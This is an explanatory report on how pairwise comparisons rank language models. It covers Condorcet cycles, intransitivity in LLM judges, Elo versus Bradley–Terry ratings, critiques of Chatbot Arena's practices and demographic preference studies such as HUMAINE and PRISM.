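Condorcet cycles arise only when people disagree in certain ways. If people differ only in their ideal answer length, and each person likes an answer less the further it is from that length, majority preferences cannot form a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a cycle somewhere among the possible answers becomes nearly certain as the number of answers grows, but the proof assumes that preferences are drawn at random. Real people's preferences agree much more than random ones do.

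Finally, the judge may be inconsistent. A judge who flips a coin for each of three pairs produces a circle in two of the eight possible outcomes, or 25 percent of the time. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of inconsistency with the coefficient of consistency, a statistic from the 1940s. It is 1 when no three options form a circle and 0 when there are as many circles as possible. With 20 models there are 1,140 sets of three, of which at most 330 can be circular.

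A judge can have a high coefficient and still be unfair. A judge who always picks the longer answer never produces a circle, however badly that serves people who want short ones. Pokharel and colleagues also point out that a judge could rank the options at random on each run and report choices that fit that ranking perfectly. Each run would be consistent, but rankings from different runs would be unrelated.

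Better judging can remove circles caused by a judge's errors, but not circles caused by real disagreement within a group. To tell the two apart, researchers would need the same people to judge all three pairs of models, preferably more than once. From scattered votes like those on Chatbot Arena, researchers cannot tell whether the people in a group are each consistent or each choose in circles.

### One group with a circle and one without

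Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, give an invented example with three models and two groups of users:

| Comparison | English speakers | Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 beats model 2 | 80% | 80% |
| Model 2 beats model 3 | 80% | 80% |
| Model 1 beats model 3 | 80% | 20% |

A researcher who compares model 1 with model 2 will report that model 1 is better for both groups by the same margin. A researcher who compares it with model 3 will report that it is much better for English speakers and much worse for Spanish speakers. Both reports are correct, but model 1 is better for both groups only when compared with model 2.

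Measuring how well the reference serves each group doesn't help here, although it resolved the contradictions in the previous section. That method adds each model's gain to the reference's level, and the Spanish speakers' choices imply different levels depending on where the calculation starts. Comparing two models through a shared reference can also fail. Among Spanish speakers, model 2 wins 80 percent of comparisons against model 3, and model 1 wins 20 percent. From these rates, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that model 1 wins only 6 percent of comparisons with model 2, but model 1 actually wins 80 percent.

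Language groups disagree about which models are better. Khalaf and colleagues divided votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) by the language of the prompt. For the five pairs of models with the most disagreement, two randomly chosen language groups preferred opposite models 42 to 47 percent of the time. Such disagreement can produce a Condorcet cycle when researchers pool the groups, but it doesn't show that any one group's preferences are circular.

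### Circles in AlpacaEval

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for intransitivity among 20 models on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. The judges were GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, two OpenAI models from 2023. Each judge read every pair of answers twice in each order, and Xu and colleagues averaged the probabilities it assigned to preferring each answer. They counted an average between 47.5 and 52.5 percent as a tie.

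They then examined four sets of three models in detail. The table gives the percentage of instructions on which a judge's preferences were intransitive, first with the tie rule and then without it:

| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| All far apart in quality | 4.0 → 0.2 | 21.4 → 1.1 |
| One clearly better, two similar | 6.0 → 1.2 | 22.5 → 0.2 |
| Two similar, one clearly worse | 4.0 → 1.0 | 22.9 → 1.9 |
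| All similar | 8.5 → 2.9 | 20.9 → 2.0 |

With the tie rule, GPT-4-Turbo was intransitive on 4 to 8 percent of instructions and GPT-3.5-Turbo on 21 to 23 percent. Xu and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weaker judge, is much less transitive. But their count includes cases where A beats B while both tie with C, and small differences in quality can easily produce that pattern. Without the tie rule, both judges' rates fall below 3 percent and the large difference between them disappears.

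GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among the three similar models were intransitive on 68 of the 805 instructions with the tie rule and on 23 without it. On 67 of the 68, its preference in at least one pair depended on which answer came first. Asking it to reason before choosing reduced the effect of answer order but raised the number of intransitive cases from 68 to 153.

Xu and colleagues found no hard cycles between whole models when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions. But they found one when they used a single judgment per comparison, with the answers in random order: Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B-Chat.

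Soft intransitivity remained in the more careful version. GPT-4-Turbo, which was also one of the competitors, won 50 percent of comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68 percent with Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4-Turbo should therefore also have won 68 percent against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72 percent. If the preferences were recorded as wins and losses, this 4-point difference would be about 1.5 standard errors. Averaged probabilities vary less than wins and losses, so the difference could still be real. But it could also come from averaging over different types of prompts, as in the example with factual and creative ones.

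Xu and colleagues ranked the 20 models 20 times, using each model in turn as the reference, and only 20 percent of the models had the same rank every time. On average, any two of the rankings gave 61 percent of the models the same rank. Keeping exactly the same rank is a demanding standard, because when two nearly equal models trade places, both change rank. Some of these changes are probably noise, and saturation can cause others. So although the result is good evidence that exact ranks depend on the reference, it is weak evidence of circular preferences.

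### Newer judges and human votes

Newer studies disagree about how often language-model judges produce true circles. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) tested six small models as judges, including GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, on 200 school texts and 200 student essays. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, and a choice that changed with the order counted as a tie. None of the judges produced a true circle on either set.

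In 4 to 29 percent of sets of three, the judges did produce a pattern in which A tied with B and B tied with C, but A beat C or lost to it. *TrustJudge* (2025) classifies this as an inconsistency separate from circles. It may not be an error, because two differences that are each too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. Gemma-3-4B had the most of these cases but ranked the texts about as accurately as GPT-5.4-nano, which had far fewer.

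On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found true circles in 4.7 percent of cases with GPT-4o as the judge, 12.2 percent with Llama-4 and 15.3 percent with Gemini-2.5. Guessing would produce 25 percent. Counting order-dependent choices as ties removes many unstable judgments, which may explain part of the difference from Brocai and Becker's results. The texts Brocai and Becker used may also have differed more obviously than answers from competing models do. Neither study tested the strongest judges now available. These may do better, since *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that GPT-4o was less intransitive than the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

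Some of the inconsistency in language models is systematic. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open models choose repeatedly between jokes, people in moral dilemmas, cities by population and isotopes by half-life. The choices violated strong stochastic transitivity by more than random error around a single ranking would explain, even with the wording and order fixed. Chawla and colleagues propose that a model switches between several rankings, each internally consistent. If so, a single judge's preferences can run in a circle, as the majority preferences of Condorcet's three voters do. However, strong stochastic transitivity is a strict standard, and it can fail just because some options are harder to judge than others.

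Human votes between whole models show similar patterns. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) checked Chatbot Arena votes on text, web search, image generation and questions about images. Strong transitivity failed in all four sets of votes. Weak transitivity held for text and search but failed for the two image sets. In each set, one model still beat all the others.

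In the image generation circle, model B beat D with 52 percent of votes, D beat C with 52 percent, and C beat B with 51 percent. A win rate of 52 percent needs about 2,500 votes to be two standard errors above 50 percent, and a win rate of 51 percent needs about 10,000, so a circle with margins this small could easily be noise.

Xing tested for noise and found a circular component in Chatbot Arena votes that was larger than sampling noise would explain. Human preferences between models therefore seem to be intransitive to some degree. But outright cycles, where model A beats B overall, B beats C, and C beats A, look rare, and the clearest examples involve models that are nearly equal.

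Failing to find circles doesn't prove that there are none. Most tests assume transitivity and look for evidence against it, so with a small sample they usually fail to reject it. Toyoda's test assumes the opposite, and accepts transitivity only if the data rule out a circle in every set of three models. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with 55 percent of the votes, the test needs about 420 votes per pair to conclude that the preferences are transitive. With 52 percent, it needs about 2,600.

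Circles that arise by chance can distort comparisons between groups, because small groups supply fewer votes. If three models are equally good for a group, votes on the three pairs will form a circle 25 percent of the time. If one model is slightly better, a large group's votes will usually show this, while a small group's may still form a circle by chance. A minority could then seem to have less coherent preferences than the majority only because fewer of its members voted.

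### What a round robin repairs

Xu and colleagues recommend a round robin, in which every model is compared with every other, followed by a Bradley–Terry fit to all the results. The ranking then doesn't depend on a single opponent, and the comparisons can reveal circles that a single reference would hide. The round robin also brought their ranking slightly closer to Chatbot Arena's. After an adjustment for answer length, the standard AlpacaEval ranking disagreed with Chatbot Arena on the order of 17 of the 190 pairs of models, while the round-robin ranking disagreed on 13.

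A round robin of 20 models requires 190 pairings instead of 19, and a fairness study has to run them all in every group. Xu and colleagues reduce the number of pairings by matching each new model with opponents of similar strength, which takes about five pairings on a leaderboard of 20 and produces nearly the same ranking. With three models, a round robin adds only one pairing, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing all the pairs in that case.

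Preferences can still run in a circle in a round robin, where every model is compared with every other. In the example from Khalaf and colleagues, each model wins 80 percent of comparisons with one rival and 20 percent with the other among Spanish speakers, so all three average 50 percent. They would also average 50 percent if Spanish speakers had no preference among the models.

The averages also depend on which models take part. If the developer of model 2 enters an identical copy, model 1's average among Spanish speakers rises from 50 to 60 percent, because it now has two opponents that it usually beats. Model 3's average falls to 40 percent. The English speakers' averages stay at 80, 50 and 20 percent. The gap between the two groups' averages for model 1 shrinks from 30 points to 20, although nobody's preferences have changed.

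Even without a hard cycle, a model that beats every rival can finish second. In an example based on one by Xing, A beats both B and C with 60 percent of the votes, while B beats C with 88 percent. B's average win rate is 64 percent and A's is 60, and a Bradley–Terry fit also puts B first. Xing shows how this can happen when A really is the best of the three, because people may easily see that B is better than C but have trouble noticing what makes A better than either, such as avoiding a subtle factual error. More votes would not correct the ranking, because new voters would have the same trouble.

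Researchers can avoid these problems by publishing the win rate for every pair of models in every group alongside any average. Readers could then look for what Khalaf and colleagues call a robust Condorcet winner, a model that wins or ties against every other model in every group. Its standing doesn't depend on which tested model it is compared with. Their example has no such model, because English speakers prefer model 1 to both others, but Spanish speakers prefer model 3 to model 1. In that situation, Khalaf and colleagues would choose between models by lottery.

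## Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings computed for each group

Comparing 20 models in pairs produces 190 win rates for each group of users. Leaderboards usually condense such win rates into one score per model, and researchers can do the same separately for each group. Each score only reflects how a model compares with the other models in that group's judgment, so a model that scores 1174 in one group and 1347 in another does not necessarily serve the second group better.

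### From votes to scores

When Chatbot Arena opened in May 2023, it rated models with the system that Arpad Elo had designed for chess. Each player has a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a game. If A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, A's expected score is

$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

After the game, A's rating changes by $K(S_A-E_A)$, where $S_A$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $K$ controls how far one game can move a rating. *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual chess values of $K$ as 16 for experienced players and 32 for novices.

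Suppose model A has a rating of 1500 and model B has 1400, so A's expected score is 0.64. With $K=32$, a win for A moves 32 × 0.36 = 11.5 points from B to A, and a win for B moves 20.5 points from A to B. The two ratings add up to 2900 either way.

Elo's formula is the Bradley–Terry curve in different units. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and one unit of log-odds is about 174 points. But Elo processes votes one at a time, so recent votes count more than old ones. This suits chess players, who improve and decline, better than it suits most language models, which stay the same until their developers replace them.

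Elo ratings depend on the order of the votes, so two groups with the same win rates can get different ratings. Suppose each group compares models A and B 20 times, and each model wins ten. In the first group, all of A's wins come before B's, and in the second, all of B's wins come first. If the models start with equal ratings and $K=32$, B ends about 130 points ahead in the first group, which predicts that B will win 68 percent of the time. In the second group, A ends ahead by the same amount.

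Real votes are seldom sorted so neatly, but Boubdir and colleagues found that order also affects ratings in random sequences. They simulated 1,000 comparisons, shuffled the same results into different orders and recalculated the ratings. The ratings were stable when one model won 60 percent of the time, but when the two models were nearly equal, a single order could put the wrong one ahead, especially with a large $K$. In a simulation where A beat B 54 percent of the time and B beat C 51 percent, one order gave A a rating of 1407, B 1386 and C 1406, putting C above B. Averaging over 100 orders restored the expected ranking, and they recommend using at least that many.

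A small $K$ makes ratings less erratic but slower to reach their proper values, which distorts comparisons between groups of different sizes. With $K=1$, a model that wins 75 percent of comparisons with a single opponent leads by about 43 points after 100 votes and 173 after 1,000, and the lead approaches 191 with more votes. A large group would therefore seem to prefer the model much more strongly than a small group with identical preferences.

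LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update from the research group that founded the site, explains why it gave up Elo that December. LMSYS had already tried averaging over 1,000 random orders. But it had the complete record of votes and expected most models to stay the same, so it had no need to update ratings one vote at a time. It switched to fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once. The fit finds the scores $R$ that make the recorded votes most probable, by maximizing

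$$\sum_{j\neq k} v_{j\succ k}\,\log\frac{e^{R_j}}{e^{R_j}+e^{R_k}}$$

where $v_{j\succ k}$ is the number of times model $j$ beat model $k$. LMSYS counted a tie as half a win for each side. With only two models and 64 wins out of 100, the best fit puts the winner 0.58 units ahead, or 100 points on the Elo scale. With more models, the scores are a compromise between all the pairs, and the order of the votes makes no difference. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, add that Elo ratings don't converge to the true scores, while the Bradley–Terry fit does if true scores exist.

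The new method assumes that neither the models nor the voters change. LMSYS therefore began to rate the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 separately. The March version scored 1201 and the June version 1152. Users may have preferred the March version, but LMSYS also suggested that the site's users, or what they asked, might have changed between the two periods.

### A separate zero for each group

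A Bradley–Terry fit needs a rule to set its zero point. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions one that makes the scores sum to zero. Elo updates have a similar effect automatically. If every model starts at 1400, the average stays at 1400, because votes only move points from one model to another.

When researchers apply the same rule in every group, the average score is the same in every group, even in one for which all the models are poor. Take three models and two groups with a choice sensitivity of 1, and set the average score to 1000:

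| Model | Level for group A | Level for group B | Score in group A | Score in group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 4 | 1174 | 1347 |
| Y | 8 | 2 | 1000 | 1000 |
| Z | 7 | 0 | 826 | 653 |

Model X has a higher score in group B than in group A, although it is worth less than half as much to group B. Even the worst model for group A serves that group better than the best model for group B serves group B. The scores are more spread out in group B only because the models differ more for that group.

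Researchers might try to fix this by pinning one model to the same score in both groups. If they pin model Z to 1000, X scores 1347 in group A and 1695 in group B, and Y scores 1174 and 1347, so both models seem to serve group B better. If they pin X to 1000, Y scores 826 in group A and 653 in group B, and Z scores 653 and 305, so both seem to serve group B worse. Pinning a model assumes that it serves the groups equally well, which is the same assumption that caused trouble with a single reference model. To put the scores with Z pinned on a common scale, the researchers would need to know that Z is worth 7 to group A and 0 to group B, and raise all of group A's scores by about 1,216 points relative to group B's.

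Researchers also cannot add a term for each group to the model and estimate it from the votes. If a group finds all the answers better or worse, the effect applies equally to both answers in every pair and cancels. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in May 2026 the site added terms for two biases it had found in votes from one kind of session. Voters favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Researchers can estimate these biases because each one can favor one answer over the other.

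Chess ratings have the same problem when two pools of players seldom meet. Suppose a club of masters and a school club both start their members at 1500 and play only among themselves. Both averages stay at 1500, so the best pupil may have a higher rating than an average master. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, quote Elo's description of a rating as an estimate of playing strength computed from a player's "performance in competition with other players", which means that players outside the pool don't affect the rating.

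A few games between the clubs would connect the two scales. If the best pupil visits the masters and loses nearly every game, the organizers learn how far apart the clubs are, because the pupil plays about equally well in both places. Language models compete in every group, but this doesn't connect the groups' scales in the same way, because a model can write excellent English and poor Yoruba. Treating it as equally good in both is the same as pinning its score.

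The problem also applies to leaderboards for different subjects. In November 2025 Arena introduced eight leaderboards for occupational fields, including medicine and law. A model that scores higher in medicine than in law is not necessarily better at medicine, because its rivals may be weaker there.

A group's zero point can also shift when the set of models changes. If nobody in group A had judged model Z, and the researchers still set the average to 1000, X's score in that group would be 1087 instead of 1174.

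### When one score per model isn't enough

A single rating scale can't represent circular preferences. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from the board game Go. One version of the program AlphaGo beat a second version in 70 percent of games, the second version always beat the program Zen, and Zen beat the first version in 60 percent of games. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favorite in two of the three pairings.

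To fix this, Balduzzi and colleagues gave each player extra numbers that describe the circular part of the results, and this method predicted all three favorites correctly. Bertrand and colleagues proposed a related method with two scores per player. Either method could describe a group with circular preferences more accurately than a single rating per player, but neither gives the groups' ratings a common zero.

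A single score can also misrepresent preferences that aren't circular. In an example from the previous section, model A won 60 percent of the votes against B and 60 percent against C, but a Bradley–Terry fit ranked B first because B won 88 percent against C. Bertrand and colleagues show that Elo ratings can fail in the same way. Such errors can make two groups appear to disagree when they don't. If a second group differed only in giving B 60 percent of the votes against C, the fit would rank A first for that group, even though both groups prefer A to each of the other models. Researchers should therefore check the direct comparisons before reporting that two groups disagree about the best model.

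Balduzzi and colleagues point out that duplicate models can distort Elo ratings, just as they distort average win rates. Hays and colleagues prove that entering copies can also help a developer, even if all voters have the same preferences and the Bradley–Terry model is correct. Each copy receives its own votes, so the developer gets another chance at a lucky score. Hays and colleagues propose that developers rank their own models in advance. If the votes contradict a developer's ranking, the models involved all receive the lowest score among them.

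Chance affects ratings more in groups that cast fewer votes. Hays and colleagues report that Arena's top model won only 58 percent of comparisons with the 20th-place model, which corresponds to a rating difference of about 56 points. A model's rating has a standard error of about 11 points with 1,000 votes and about 35 points with 100, so in a group that has cast only 100 votes on a model, chance alone could move it many places in the group's ranking.

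### Ratings as a voting rule

If voters disagree, a single set of scores may not describe them all, but the Bradley–Terry fit still produces a ranking. If all models face the same mix of opponents, this ranking is the same as the ranking by average win rate. Halpern and colleagues trace the explanation back to Zermelo's early work. At the best fit, each model's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, and against the same mix of opponents, a higher score always means a higher predicted average.

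This is the Borda count, a voting rule named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician, in which an option earns a point for each rival that a voter ranks below it. In the next table, a majority group casts 60 percent of the votes and a minority group casts 40 percent, and the figures are average win rates against the other two models:

| Model | Majority | Minority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
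| X | 60% | 20% | 44% |
| Y | 55% | 65% | 59% |
| Z | 35% | 65% | 47% |

The combined leaderboard puts Y first and the majority's favorite, X, last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favoring broadly acceptable options over those with strong but narrower support. Here the minority benefits because its dislike of X outweighs the majority's mild preference for it. But if the minority cast less than 10 percent of the votes, X would come first. Separate rankings for each group would show the disagreement in either case.

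The ranking also depends on which pairs people see. Gölz and colleagues warn that Chatbot Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often. They also prove that, for some ways of choosing pairs, there is no limit to how much less useful the top model can be than another on the list. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, describes reweighting votes to cancel the effect of uneven sampling. Researchers who compute scores for separate groups would need to apply such a correction within each group, because the groups may have seen different pairs. A group that joined the site later, for example, will have seen more of the newer models.

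### Private testing and unequal access

The most prominent critique of Chatbot Arena concerns how it treated developers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million comparisons covering 243 models. They found that a few large developers had tested many versions privately and could choose to publish only the best. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the period before Llama 4's release. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the site.

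Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received under 30 percent. The site had quietly retired 205 of the 243 models but officially listed only 47 as retired. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training set from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on the ArenaHard benchmark rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent.

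LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed several of these points. It said that any developer could test private versions, capacity permitting, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It objected that ArenaHard uses a language model as its judge, so the experiment didn't show how the site's human voters would respond. LMArena also estimated that choosing the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes would raise a score by only about 11 points, and that the advantage would fade as new votes arrived. The larger gains in the critique came from a simulation in which Singh and colleagues chose how much the versions varied, so LMArena's estimate is probably a better guide to the effect of luck. That estimate doesn't include any real improvement from adapting a model to the tastes of the site's voters.

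Luck could have a larger effect on group ratings. If a developer chose among 50 equally good versions by their scores in a language with only a tenth as many votes, the same arithmetic would give an advantage of about 35 points in that language. Separately, if developers train on what Arena's voters like, groups that seldom vote will have less influence on the models, and no one could tell from those groups' own ratings whether the models had become worse for them.

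Retiring models can also weaken comparisons between groups. Singh and colleagues show that retirements can violate the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model and make rankings less reliable. A group that joined after the site retired a model has no votes on it, so the group's scores cover a different set of models than earlier users' scores do.

Arena has since addressed some of these criticisms. In September 2025 it began labeling the scores of privately tested models as preliminary until enough new votes had arrived after release. It now keeps a public list of retired models. It also filters out users with statistically unusual voting patterns to remove arbitrary votes. If such a filter counted frequent disagreement with the majority as unusual, it could exclude people from a minority with different tastes, so anyone computing group ratings should check how many votes each group loses.

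### What group ratings can show

Group ratings can show which models each group prefers and whether the groups disagree. If one group prefers model A to B and another prefers B to A, neither the lack of a fixed zero on the rating scale nor a difference in choice sensitivity can explain the reversal. In the LMArena votes that Khalaf and colleagues divided by language, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest model overall but did noticeably worse in some languages.

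Small differences in order between groups can arise by chance. Suppose two groups have identical preferences, and one model's true score is 10 points higher than another's in both. If each group casts 1,000 votes on each model, the difference between the models' estimated scores has a standard error of about 16 points within each group. The two groups will then rank the models in opposite orders about 38 percent of the time. Arena now reports the best and worst rank each model could have, given the uncertainty in the scores. Reporting this range for every group would keep readers from mistaking many chance differences for real ones.

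The distances between models are harder to compare across groups, because they also depend on choice sensitivity. Group ratings can still help a developer choose among existing models. In the example with models X, Y and Z, both groups rank X first, so a developer who can offer only one of the three can choose X for both groups. But the ratings don't show that X serves group B worse than any of the three models serves group A, so a developer relying on them would see no reason to build something better for group B.

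## What human preference studies have found across groups

Chatbot Arena's voters are anonymous volunteers, so researchers who want ratings by age or politics have to recruit people themselves. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (ICLR 2026) describes one such study, HUMAINE, which covered 28 models and 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. The researchers, Nora Petrova, Andrew Gordon and Enzo Blindow, work for Prolific, which supplied the participants. Prolific sells access to demographically varied samples, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that models need testing on them. The team did release its data for others to check.

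### How HUMAINE works

The researchers defined 22 overlapping groups, or strata: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political groups in the US and five in the UK. Participants chose their own topics and talked with two anonymous models side by side for at least three turns. Every message went to both models so that the conversations stayed comparable. They then picked a winner or declared a tie on four specific qualities and overall, which produced 119,890 judgments from about 24,000 comparisons.

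The team fitted a single Bradley–Terry–Davidson model to all the comparisons. When a participant compares models $i$ and $j$, the advantage of $i$ is

$$\eta=(\theta_i-\theta_j)+\frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\,(\Delta u_i-\Delta u_j)$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's overall score, and $\Delta u_i$ adds up three adjustments to it, for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. The chances of a win for $i$ and of a tie are

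$$P(i\text{ wins})=\frac{e^{\eta}}{e^{\eta}+e^{-\eta}+\nu},\qquad P(\text{tie})=\frac{\nu}{e^{\eta}+e^{-\eta}+\nu}$$

where $\nu$ controls how common ties are. The model is hierarchical, meaning that it learns from the data how much age groups usually differ, and likewise for ethnic and political groups, and pulls each adjustment toward zero accordingly. For the overall ranking, the team weighted the adjustments by each group's share of the population in the census.

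Model rankings varied most by age. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first in the US and second in the UK among people aged 18 to 34, but fifth and tenth among those 55 and over. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the overall winner, did better with older participants.

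These are differences in how the groups rank the models. HUMAINE's centered adjustments have no common zero, so they don't show how well the models serve any group. Prolific's *HUMAINE*, a post about the study, nevertheless concludes that models are "not serving younger and older users equally well". People over 55 could value Magistral more than people under 35 do and still rank it fifth, if they valued four other models even more.

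The study also collected a measure closer to absolute quality. GPT-4.1 classified 92.6 percent of the conversations as achieving the user's purpose, based on their transcripts. Splitting that figure by age would be a rough but more direct check on the company's claim.

Older participants also declared more ties. On the overall question, the tie rate was 9.7 percent for ages 18 to 34 and 12.5 percent for 55 and over. Each age band had at least 3,700 comparisons, and the difference is nearly four standard errors, so it is probably real. The difference hardly affects win rates when a tie counts as half a win. A model that wins 60 percent of the decided comparisons in both groups would have a win rate of 59.0 percent in the younger group and 58.8 percent in the older group. If a tie counted as a win for neither side, the win rates would be 54.2 and 52.5 percent.

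The gap in tie rates was wider for task performance, at 32 percent for the youngest group and 39 percent for the oldest. Older people may see less difference between the models, or they may be more willing to call a tie. HUMAINE's statistical model can't easily separate these explanations, because it uses the same $\nu$ for every group. Extra ties from older people will tend to pull its estimates for the models closer together in that group.

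### How small a gap the data can detect

The 28 models form 378 possible pairs, and each stratum had between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or about five to seven per pair on average. A win rate from six comparisons has a standard error of 20 points. Across all opponents, an average model had only 130 to 190 comparisons per stratum, which gives a standard error of about 4 points.

Comparing two groups takes more data, because both win rates are uncertain. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of $d$, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, researchers need about this many comparisons without ties in each group:

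$$n\approx\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

For win rates $p$ near 50 percent, this gives:

| True gap between two groups' win rates | Comparisons needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 |
| 5 points | 1,570 |
| 3 points | 4,360 |
| 2 points | 9,800 |

The earlier figure of 1,240 for a 5-point gap assumes that the researchers predict in advance which group will have the higher win rate.

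HUMAINE spread its comparisons over 378 pairs of models. It could reliably detect a gap between two strata from a single model's own comparisons only if the gap was at least 14 to 17 points. If everyone had compared the same two models, it could have detected a 5-point gap between any two strata.

The estimates therefore depend heavily on pooling, which uses data from all groups to estimate each group's win rates. Suppose a model's win rate in a group typically differs from its overall win rate by 2 points. If its win rate among one small group's votes is 10 points above the overall rate, with a standard error of 4 points, the pooled estimate will be only about 2 points above. This is sensible protection against chance, because even if all the groups had identical tastes, about 31 of the 616 combinations of model and stratum would look unusual at the 5 percent level.

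Pooling pulls estimates for smaller groups more strongly toward the average, so a small group with unusual preferences looks more typical than it is. This is a problem for fairness studies, which are partly meant to find such groups. Pooling may also exaggerate how much more age matters than ethnicity or politics, because ethnicity and politics divide people into more and smaller groups.

HUMAINE provides even less evidence about combinations of characteristics. Its model assumes that the effects of age, ethnicity and politics simply add up. In a check using tie rates, combinations of age and politics accounted for 7 percent of the variation between groups in the US. In the UK, combinations of politics and ethnicity accounted for about 50 percent. Some of the UK figure is probably noise, since the data included only 26 observations from Black supporters of Reform UK.

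Census weights correct the balance between younger and older participants, but people over 55 who take paid online studies are probably still more comfortable with computers than others their age. If so, HUMAINE's older group poorly represents the older people who struggle most with chatbots.

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* extends the data to June 2026 and 51 models. It reports that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1 percent of how people judge, including which qualities decide their choice. Yet DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship rank three or four places higher in the US than in the UK, while Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models do better in the UK. Prolific explains that a slight tendency in each person can change a ranking when averaged over thousands of people.

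If a model wins 55 percent of comparisons in one group and 45 percent in another of the same size, group membership explains just 1 percent of the variance in votes. A 10-point gap would matter to most developers, but knowing someone's group would be almost useless for predicting what that person will choose.

The extended data also suggest that the largest differences between people are not demographic. Prolific sorted votes into types by how the specific judgments related to the overall choice, for example whether one model won on every quality. For the most compared pairs, win shares differed by 25 to 40 points between types. Part of this difference is expected because the types come from the same ratings as the votes. Still, it is consistent with the concern that averages for an age group or a country can hide large differences in what people want.

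### How the choice of people changes who is satisfied

An earlier study, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), collected ratings as well as choices. In late 2023, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 models, all now long out of date. Participants wrote their own prompts, saw up to four answers and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. Unlike a choice, a rating can show that a group found all the answers poor. However, Kirk and colleagues warn that ratings are harder to compare between people than rankings are.

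Model rankings differed by region. Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than it did overall, and Llama-7b ranked seven places lower among those from Asia. Some of this is noise, because the order of the top ten models changed even across random samples of 100 people.

The most useful experiment for fairness tested how well a model chosen by a small group suits the whole population. Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from their representative US and UK samples and found the model each group rated highest. They then measured that model's average rating across the whole population and how often people would choose it. They also drew groups of 100 that were all men, all white, or all aged 45 and over.

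Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that suited the population badly. Drawing people from only one part of the population tended to leave everyone else worse off. But groups of 100 white people picked models that suited the population better on average than representative groups of the same size did, even though non-white participants were worse off. A developer who looked only at the population average would have preferred the all-white sample.

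No single model came close to satisfying everyone. In the US, the most popular model would be a person's first choice 45 percent of the time when shown with three others chosen at random, well above the 25 percent expected by chance. Most people would still have preferred one of the other three.

PRISM was more international than HUMAINE, but all its participants spoke English, and Agarwal and colleagues criticize its strong tilt toward Western countries. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) invited 530 of the participants back in 2025 to compare four models without knowing which was which. The base model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The second was a version of it trained on everyone's PRISM ratings, and the third was a version also trained on the participant's own ratings. The fourth was a Llama model with a description of the participant in its prompt.

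| Model | Share of first choices |
|---|---|
| Trained on the participant's own ratings too | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% |
| Base model | 22.0% |
| Given a description of the participant | 17.7% |

Most of the improvement came from training on a varied population, and adapting the model to the individual added little. Models given only the participant's demographics averaged a rating of 52, compared with 65 for the individually trained model. Shorter answers account for much of that gap, so the gap is weak evidence that demographic information does harm. It is consistent with Prolific's finding that demographics reveal little about what one person wants.

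The follow-up also shows how noisy ratings are. When participants both rated and ranked the same four models, their highest-rated model was also their top-ranked one only 68.8 percent of the time.

### When groups ask different questions

People in HUMAINE and PRISM chose their own topics, which makes the conversations realistic but also makes gaps between groups hard to explain. A model may win less often in one group because people there ask different questions, prefer different answers to the same question, or get different answers from the model.

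Kirk and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented case in which men ask more about aliens and GPT-4 is weak on that topic. GPT-4 would then win less often among men even if men and women had identical tastes.

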